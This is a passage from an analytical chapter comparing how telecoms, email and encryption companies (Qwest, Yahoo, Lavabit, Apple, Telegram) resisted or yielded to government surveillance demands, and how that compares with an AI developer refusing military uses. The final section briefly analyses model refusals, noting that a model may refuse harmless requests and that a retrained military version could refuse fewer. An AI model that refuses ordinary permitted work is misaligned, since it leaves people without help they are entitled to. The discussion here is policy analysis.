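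James Payne, who headed Qwest's government business, supports part of this story. According to Vuong (2007), in *Nacchio affects spy probe*, he recalled Nacchio telling the NSA that Qwest could not do what its general counsel had advised against, but might agree if the agency found a lawful way. Payne gave conflicting accounts of whether that meeting concerned the Groundbreaker contract. He denied in July 2006 that it was about big contracts, then said in October that it had been about Groundbreaker, and an email he wrote at the time supports the later account (emptywheel, *The Prosecutors’ Response to Nacchio*).

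Prosecutors answered that Qwest had not been shut out. According to emptywheel's *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio*, it was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the group of companies that won Groundbreaker. This weakens Nacchio's claim but doesn't disprove it, because a subcontractor's share may have been much smaller than what he had hoped for. In 2006, his own lawyer had also given a different date for the request for call records, the fall of 2001, though the NSA may have made two separate requests.

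Other agencies kept buying from Qwest. In July 2002, a team that included Qwest had just won a 15-year contract with the Federal Aviation Administration, and Qwest expected to announce three more significant federal contracts within a month, according to Route Fifty's *Qwest seeks edge in federal market* (2002). It later won a ten-year contract with the Defense Logistics Agency, which, like the NSA, is part of the Pentagon (InternetNews' *Qwest Gets Defensive*). Any retaliation was therefore probably limited to purchases by the NSA and perhaps other intelligence agencies. Qwest's status as a federal supplier was also reviewed, but apparently because of fraud cases, according to InternetNews' *Qwest Awaits High-Stakes Decision*.

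### What the criminal case settled

The charges against Nacchio concerned his stock sales, not surveillance. Qwest had told investors to expect revenue of $21.3 billion to $21.7 billion in 2001. It was meeting its early targets largely by selling long leases on its fiber-optic network and counting all the money up front. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Nacchio* (2008) describes the warnings inside the company. In September 2000, two analysts wrote that revenue might fall $900 million short of the public forecast. The following April, an executive told Nacchio that the market for leases was "drying up". Nacchio reaffirmed the company's forecast to investors that month and sold 1,255,000 shares in less than three weeks. In September he cut the forecast by $1 billion.

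A jury convicted former Qwest chief executive Joseph Nacchio in April 2007 on 19 counts of insider trading, covering $52 million in stock sales, and acquitted him on the other counts, according to the Justice Department's *Former Qwest Chief Executive Officer Joseph Nacchio Convicted on 19 Counts* (2007). The judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

Nacchio wanted to tell the jury that he was optimistic about Qwest because he knew of secret government contracts it was likely to win. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence, and the appeals court agreed. It reasoned that an executive with both good and bad inside information must either disclose it or not trade, so he can't trade if the good news is classified and he can't disclose it. Nacchio's evidence could not have cleared him even if it was all true, so the courts never had to decide whether the NSA had retaliated.

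The same ruling ordered a new trial on the ground that the judge had wrongly excluded a financial expert. The full appeals court reversed that decision 5–4 in February 2009 and reinstated the conviction, according to the ABA Journal's *En Banc Appeals Court Reinstates Conviction of Ex-Qwest CEO*.

The size of the contract also counts against Nacchio's explanation. Even if the NSA had paid Qwest the full $200 million in 2001, the money would have covered only a fifth of the $1 billion shortfall. Contracts worth billions could have reduced the shortfall substantially, but only if Qwest had received much of the money that year.

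There is little reason to believe that the prosecution was retaliation. The analysts' warning came five months before the February meeting, and the Justice Department dates the indictment to December 2005, nearly five years after the meeting. Richard Notebaert, the successor who ended the NSA talks, is not known to have faced charges. The conviction alone doesn't rule out retaliation, because an official with a grudge could still have picked someone who was guilty.

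Why Qwest lost the Groundbreaker contract is harder to judge. The NSA probably did ask for something Qwest considered illegal, and it may have held the refusal against the company when it awarded the contract. Settling the question would require the agency's records of how it compared the bidders.

### How Congress removed the cost of yielding

A carrier that gave the NSA its customer records risked a Federal Communications Commission fine of up to $1.325 million for each violation of the privacy rules. USA Today noted that one "violation" might cover a single customer or a million. For Qwest, which had 14 million customers, the maximum fine could therefore be about $19 million or $19 trillion. No regulator would have collected the larger sum, but Qwest's lawyers could reasonably worry about any amount between the two.

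Customers could also sue. In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, filed the class action Hepting v. AT&T. After USA Today's report that May, plaintiffs sued AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth for $200 billion, according to a follow-up article by Drinkard.

Congress ended these lawsuits with a law enacted on July 10, 2008. Section 802 requires a court to dismiss a case against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies that the help fell into certain categories, including help given under a court order or at the attorney general's direction (Willamette Law Online, 2011). Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that AT&T qualified. The government then asked a federal court in San Francisco to dismiss every claim against the carriers on this ground alone, and the court agreed. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had interfered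 with pending cases and given the attorney general too much power, but in December 2011 an appeals court held that the law was constitutional (Justia's *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al*, 2011).

Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith after a terrorist attack. The NSA had told them in letters that the president had authorized the program and the attorney general had found it lawful. A phone company can't easily check such assurances in an emergency. If it expects to be sued for believing the government, it may refuse the next request, even if that request is lawful and urgent.

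But immunity also meant that companies had less to fear from complying with an unlawful request. Before 2008, the prospect of fines and lawsuits gave a carrier a financial reason to refuse, apart from its principles or reputation. Because Congress granted immunity retroactively, the companies that had cooperated never paid those penalties, while Qwest and the internet provider that declined over liability had lost business or goodwill to avoid them. A general counsel who remembers 2008 will probably give less weight to such risks when the next request comes.

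### Yahoo's secret challenge

A temporary law passed in August 2007 let the government order internet companies to turn over foreign targets' communications without a separate warrant for each target. Yahoo refused to comply and argued in the surveillance court that the orders were overbroad and violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

The court ruled against Yahoo on April 25, 2008. *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), by ZwillGen, the law firm that represented Yahoo, describes the next ten days. The lawyers could not see the ruling until April 29, when they had to read it without taking notes. They received a copy on May 5, and the government demanded to know that day whether Yahoo would comply. Yahoo appealed instead and asked the court to put the orders on hold.

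The government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt and fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week until it complied. At that rate Yahoo would have owed $1.75 million after one week, about $26 million after four and more than $7 billion after twelve. No company can hold out for long against such a fine, however much it cares about its users, so the most Yahoo could hope for was a higher court's opinion.

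Yahoo had to argue without seeing much of the evidence. The government gave the judges a classified appendix longer than the file both sides shared. The appendix included an earlier surveillance court decision on the procedures Yahoo was challenging. The director of national intelligence also told the court in a sworn statement that a delay "could cause great harm to the United States". Yahoo's lawyers first saw this material in August 2014.

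The surveillance court's review panel also ruled against Yahoo. According to The Intercept (2014), the company then became one of the first to supply data to PRISM, the NSA program for collecting internet users' emails, chats and searches.

Yahoo did win one point, as both courts rejected the government's argument that the company could not raise its users' constitutional rights. Congress later wrote this right to challenge orders into law. Without it, nobody could have contested an order until prosecutors used the resulting information against someone in a criminal trial.

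After Yahoo lost, officials showed documents from the case to other technology companies, with the court's permission, to persuade them to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. A company deciding whether to resist could see from them that Yahoo had already tried and failed.

### Why secrecy favors yielding

Yahoo's lawyers expected to wait 25 years before they could tell anyone about the 2008 case. But in June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed PRISM, and about a week later the New York Times named Yahoo as the company that had fought the case and lost. *Yahoo faced steep fines for ignoring government data demands* (Feeney, 2014) reported that the court unsealed about 1,500 pages in September 2014. Yahoo's users therefore learned of its resistance five years after the case, and got the details a year later.

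Refusing in secret doesn't help a company attract customers or recruits, so the reputational part of V in the earlier model is close to zero. Yahoo refused anyway and accepted the consequences, which makes conviction a likelier motive than it would be in a public fight. Elizabeth Banker, the in-house lawyer who managed the case, wrote that Yahoo refused because it was right and expected no publicity. Her account flatters her own work, but the secrecy of the case makes it believable. Yahoo may also have wanted a ruling to point to if its users ever found out.

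Secrecy lets officials control what a company knows about its rivals. The NSA told Qwest that every other big carrier had agreed. That was false or at least misleading if the members of Congress were right about BellSouth. Qwest could not call BellSouth to check. A company that thinks it is the only one refusing will expect its refusal to achieve less and attract more anger.

A company that yields in secret also faces no consequences until somebody leaks the program. One carrier, for example, had given the NSA call records for years at the president's request. After the New York Times exposed the wider program in December 2005, the carrier told the NSA that it would rather have a court compel it to provide them. The resulting order of May 2006 limited how many people could see the records and required more oversight, but the collection continued without a break.

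### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

In the model's terms, these companies faced quite different choices. Anthropic is included for comparison:

| | Contract at stake | Penalty for refusing | What rivals did | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest | $100 million to $200 million in two accounts, under 1% of yearly revenue | Hints about future classified work | AT&T agreed, and accounts of the others conflict | Nothing until 2006 |
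| AT&T | Payment from the NSA, amount not public | None reported | At least two other companies agreed | Nothing until late 2005 |
| Yahoo | None | $250,000 a day, doubling weekly | Several joined PRISM after Yahoo lost | Yahoo's role hidden until 2013, most of the case file until 2014 |
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Government-wide ban and exclusion from Pentagon work | Signed | Most of the dispute, as it happened |

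The contracts that Qwest and Anthropic risked were small compared with their revenue, and officials threatened both companies with the loss of other work. But Anthropic could announce its refusal and benefit from the publicity, while Qwest's spokesman still said "We can't talk about this" after newspapers had reported his company's refusal. Qwest's case is probably a better guide than Anthropic's to how a developer would respond to government demands made inside a classified program.

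The comparison between carriers and AI developers is weakest on regulation. Carriers needed government licenses and often needed approval for mergers, so officials could hurt them in ways unrelated to surveillance, and even hinting at this could be enough to pressure them. AI developers have no general license to lose, although the export order of June 2026 showed that officials can find other ways to pressure them.

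Regulation also gave the carriers a respectable reason to refuse. Qwest could say that the law prohibited it from handing over the records, and because it was asking for a court order, nobody could fairly accuse it of putting its own judgment above the government's. No comparable statute required Anthropic to keep its two bans, so it had to defend them as its own choice, which made it much easier for the Pentagon to call the refusal arrogant.

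The government also wanted existing records from telephone and internet companies, which is different from what it wants from AI developers, and some of those records were held by only one company. Qwest's refusal left a gap in the NSA's database, even though AT&T and Verizon handled some long-distance calls in its region. Only Yahoo had its users' stored email. Refusing could therefore prevent more than an AI developer's refusal does when a rival sells a similar model, but the government also had more reason to compel the company, as it did with Yahoo. An AI developer whose model became irreplaceable would be in a similar position, and the Pentagon has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

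## Encryption providers under pressure to weaken their products

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message or file on the user's device, using keys that only users' devices hold. The company that carries or stores the message or file therefore cannot read it or give anyone else a readable copy.

Qwest and Yahoo had the records that officials wanted and had to decide whether to hand them over. A company that encrypts its service end to end makes that decision when it designs the product. Officials who want the data must then ask the company to change the product, and such a change usually affects many more people than the suspect. An executive can't remove this limit by rewriting a policy, but a government can still make the product illegal or expensive to sell.

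### Lavabit and its master key

Lavabit was an email service with about 400,000 customers. Ladar Levison was its only owner and manager, according to cyb3rcrim3's *Lavabit, Encryption and Contempt* (2014). In 2013 the US government wanted information about one customer, whom the law professor Orin Kerr identified as Edward Snowden in an analysis that Dissent (2013) reposted. Snowden had just exposed the NSA's surveillance programs.

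Levison let investigators install a device to collect data about the customer's email, but Lavabit's encryption made the results useless, according to the South Carolina Law Review. The government demanded Lavabit's private key under the original surveillance order, by subpoena and by search warrant. Lavabit had a key it could surrender because its service was not fully encrypted end to end. The same key worked for every customer, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in court that surrendering it would put all 400,000 customers' communications at risk.

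On August 1, 2013, a federal judge gave Levison one day to hand over Lavabit's encryption keys. He supplied them on paper in 4-point type, Courthouse News reported. The judge then fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until it provided a usable copy, a fine that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit* dates to August 5. On August 7 Levison handed over a disk containing the keys and shut the service down, writing that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people".

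The fines came to about $10,000 over two days, at a daily rate one-fiftieth of what the government had sought against Yahoo. But a year of fines would have cost $1.8 million, a lot for a company with one owner. Levison gave the government the key but shut down the service, so the government had nothing to use the key on and his customers lost their email provider.

The government also had a fair complaint. It was investigating one person, it had court orders, and it lost six weeks of data while Levison resisted. Officials could also argue that Lavabit itself had put its other customers at risk by protecting them all with the same key.

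Levison appealed the contempt finding and lost on April 16, 2014. The appeals court did not consider his main arguments because he had not properly raised them in the lower court, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit*. The court therefore left open whether the government may seize a company's master key to investigate one customer. A company with Apple's lawyers would probably have raised those arguments properly.

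### Apple and the FBI

Apple's dispute with the FBI concerned a locked iPhone used by Syed Rizwan Farook, one of two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. On February 16, 2016, a federal court ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's password protection. The court relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets judges issue orders they need to carry out their other powers.

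Apple refused and fought the order publicly. It argued that the government was overreaching and that the software would undermine other people's security, according to Fortune's *F.B.I. Hacks San Bernardino Terrorist’s iPhone Without Apple’s Help* (2016). The order assumed that Apple's engineers could write the program, so its refusal was a choice. Unlike Levison, who had refused to surrender something he already had, Apple refused to make something new.

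On March 28 the government dropped the case because somebody else had helped it open the phone, the only reason the Justice Department (2016) gave. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, said it was much more likely that officials expected to lose and wanted to avoid setting a precedent. Officials had reason to worry, since a New York judge had already rejected a similar request about a drug suspect's phone. But the Daily Dot reported that the Justice Department was appealing that ruling, which a government afraid of precedents would be unlikely to do.

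The California court canceled its order at the government's request, according to TechRadar's *It's over*. The case therefore did not settle whether a judge can make a company write software to defeat its own security. AI developers face similar uncertainty about the Defense Production Act.

### The backups Apple left readable

Apple may have made a less visible concession to the FBI. In January 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had planned to let customers encrypt their iCloud backups end to end, but had dropped the plan about two years earlier after the FBI objected. A backup contains much of what is on the phone, so Apple could refuse to unlock a suspect's iPhone and still hand over much of its contents under a warrant for the backup.

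Reuters could not establish why Apple dropped the plan. One former employee suggested that Apple might have worried about customers locking themselves out of their data. If Apple dropped the plan because of the objection, the decision was anticipatory compliance, because no official is known to have threatened the company with a penalty.

At the end of 2022, Apple began offering the encryption after all, as an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, according to UNB. TechTarget noted that the FBI criticized it again. Since Apple went ahead despite the second objection, the first may not have been decisive either. Apple had also found a way to deal with lost keys. Users must set up a recovery contact or a recovery key before turning the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

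Privacy advocates also put pressure on Apple. In 2021 the company announced a system to check content on customers' devices for images of child abuse, and in 2022 it quietly shelved the plan after criticism (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*). By then, Apple may have become less worried about the FBI or more worried about how its customers would react.

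Outsiders did not learn of the dropped backup plan for about two years. In the earlier model, the chance of discovery (d) is very low for a protection that a company never launches, because customers are unlikely to notice that a feature they never had is missing. Officials who want readable data therefore do best to object before a product comes out.

### Apple's notice from the British government

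In January 2025 Britain's Home Office secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice requires a company to build and maintain the ability to help when officials have a warrant, which can include removing encryption the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorize surveillance. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but it must not reveal that the notice exists.

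The notice reportedly covered Apple's users anywhere in the world. The Washington Post revealed it on February 7, and two weeks later Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. Those users can no longer choose end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. Apple says 15 other kinds, such as health data, are still end-to-end encrypted by default, as are its messages and video calls. It also says it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will.

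*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple in effect complied by withdrawing the feature. That is probably right for new British users, because Apple has the keys to their data and can answer a warrant. But the demand covered the whole world, so withdrawing the feature from one country could not satisfy it, and Apple was still resisting the larger part.

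The encryption also restricts Apple. The company says it cannot automatically switch the feature off for Britons who already use it, so it has to ask them to turn it off themselves if they want to keep their iCloud accounts. In November 2026, 21 months after the withdrawal, it had still not set a deadline.

The US government intervened on Apple's side. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review in February 2025, and Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China". According to the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), an official in Britain's technology department told the Financial Times in July that the vice president was very annoyed and that the Home Office would have to back down. The judges also report that on August 19 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back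 door into Americans' data.

Apple's British customers gained little from this. In September 2025 Britain issued a new order that, according to the Financial Times, covered only British users. Two senior British figures told the paper that the US administration was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order. The administration had apparently got what it wanted for US citizens.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, who co-wrote *The Ticker Tape*, suggested to Computer Weekly that Apple might have decided it was unlikely to defeat a notice limited to Britain. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, so if it had decided that, it later changed its mind.

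On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's argument that admitting this would damage national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges said anyone could find this out by asking Google's chatbot. The judges did not publish the notice or decide whether it is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027, with issues including whether the government can use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

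A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorize access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "The online world is no different." The government believes elected governments and independent judges must make such decisions, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". The Pentagon said much the same about Anthropic. The British argument is stronger in one way, because officials would still need a warrant to read anyone's data. But police can search one suspect's house without weakening the locks on everyone else's, and Apple argues that a back door would weaken protection for its other users.

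### The arrest of Telegram's founder

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, in August 2024. According to 404 Media, they arrested him partly because Telegram had been unwilling to supply user data in a child abuse investigation. The charges against him include complicity in spreading child sexual abuse material.

On September 23, about a month after Durov's arrest, Telegram changed its rules on giving user data to the authorities. Its policy had previously allowed this only in terrorism cases, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops*. Telegram can now disclose a suspect's IP address and phone number in any criminal case that involves a breach of its terms, if a court or similar authority sends a valid order (Schneider, 2024, *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of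 terrorism*). Durov said the aim was to deter criminals from abusing the app (Fortune, 2024).

Telegram gave US authorities data on 108 users in the first nine months of 2024 and on 2,145 in the last three, according to Gizmodo, an increase from 12 a month to 715. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that the company disclosed data on 22,777 users to authorities in the first quarter of 2025. The police may also have sent more requests once they learned that Telegram would answer, so the figures do not measure only its willingness to comply.

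This is the clearest case in the chapter of a threat changing a company's conduct. The change came soon after the arrest and concerned the same subject, and when Durov explained it, he did not say why criminals had suddenly become a bigger problem that September. The government's demand is also easier to defend here than in the other cases, because few people would want an app to protect a suspect's phone number in a child abuse investigation.

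Durov was personally at risk, a factor the earlier model leaves out. An executive cannot share a prison sentence the way a company spreads lost revenue among its shareholders, so he may give up a line that the company could easily afford to keep. Officials can also threaten him without touching the company's sales. President Trump's threat of criminal consequences could have worried Anthropic's executives for the same reason, though nobody is known to have been charged.

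Durov did not give in on everything. In July 2026 French judges questioned him for the fourth time, for more than six hours (Petrov, 2026, *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции*). His lawyers say that nearly two years of investigation have produced no evidence for the charges. He has said that Telegram would sooner leave France than meet French officials' demands, and has warned that access to encrypted chats would lead to terrible leaks. In 2024 he conceded data that Telegram already had and could disclose once it changed its policy.

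### Why some companies could hold out

| Case | What officials wanted | Pressure | Publicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavabit, 2013 | A key to all its customers' email | $5,000 a day | Court refused to unseal the case | Gave up the key and closed |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | New software to open a phone | Court order | Public throughout | Refused until the government withdrew |
| Apple in Britain, from 2025 | The ability to read encrypted iCloud data | Secret legal notice | Leaked within weeks | Withdrew the feature in Britain and sued |
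| Telegram, 2024 | User data in criminal cases | Arrest of its founder | Public | Disclosed much more data |

Money mattered mainly because it gave providers time to resist. In 2016, Apple had to hold out for less than six weeks before the FBI found another way into the phone. Lavabit could not hold out long enough for anything similar to happen. But money would have been little help to Durov once the police had detained him.

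Publicity helped Apple both times. In 2016 it could tell customers why it refused, and in 2025 a leak started a public dispute between Washington and London. Secrecy would have made such a dispute much less likely, as it did for the telephone companies. But publicity helps a company only if people sympathize with the line it is defending, and Telegram was defending criminals' privacy as well as everyone else's.

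Apple could also withdraw one feature from one country and keep selling everything else there, whereas Lavabit had only one service and had to close to avoid complying. Anthropic tried something similar to Apple's approach by offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but the government then targeted Anthropic's other customers. Britain is not known to have punished Apple for the withdrawal, perhaps because it gave British officials much of what they wanted within their own country.

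The US government helped Apple by defending Americans' encrypted data from Britain, but it had its own interests, and nine years earlier the FBI had tried to make Apple break into an iPhone. A British developer resisting the British government might get similar help from Washington if American users were at risk, but an American developer resisting Washington has no stronger government to turn to.

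Four cases are too few to rank these advantages, especially as Apple had nearly all of them.

### Limits trained into AI models

Anthropic's two military bans depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, while encryption works without relying on a promise. A restriction trained into an AI model is between the two, because the model can refuse a request even if nobody at the company is watching, but the developer still has the weights and can usually retrain the model to comply.

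A developer therefore can't truthfully say it is unable to remove such a limit. Its position is closer to Apple's in 2016, when the company refused to write new software that officials wanted. Apple could argue that the software would endanger other iPhone owners. That argument is weaker for AI, because a developer can make a separate military version that refuses few requests and leave the public model unchanged. That version would endanger the public mainly if somebody stole it or if the military used it for the purpose the developer wanted to prevent.

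Refusals are also less predictable than encryption. Properly encrypted data stays unreadable without the key, but a model may refuse a request in one wording and accept it in another, or refuse something harmless. This unpredictability was part of the D.C. Circuit's concern about Claude's restrictions.

The two kinds of limit also restrict different people. Apple's encryption protects its customers from officials who want their data, while Claude's refusals restrict the customer, which in this dispute was the government. A buyer has a better reason to complain about a product that won't do what the buyer wants than an investigator has to complain about encryption on someone else's phone. Because encryption protects Apple's customers, Apple can advertise it to them, but a military supplier can hardly advertise refusals to the military.

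Developers can set limits in the contract, which leaves the product working normally, but a customer can break those limits in secret. Limits built into the model are harder to evade, but officials can describe them as defects. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that wants to keep its military business has a reason to prefer contractual limits, even though they protect the public less.

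A developer could sometimes follow encryption providers more closely by never giving the model the dangerous ability. It might, for instance, leave detailed material about biological weapons out of the training data. Officials who wanted the ability would then have to make the company train a new model, or add the missing knowledge themselves, which could take months. This would not work for mass surveillance, because a model that can combine a company's sales records can also combine records of people's movements. It might help with narrower dangers, but the developer would have to accept a less capable model before anyone had threatened the company.
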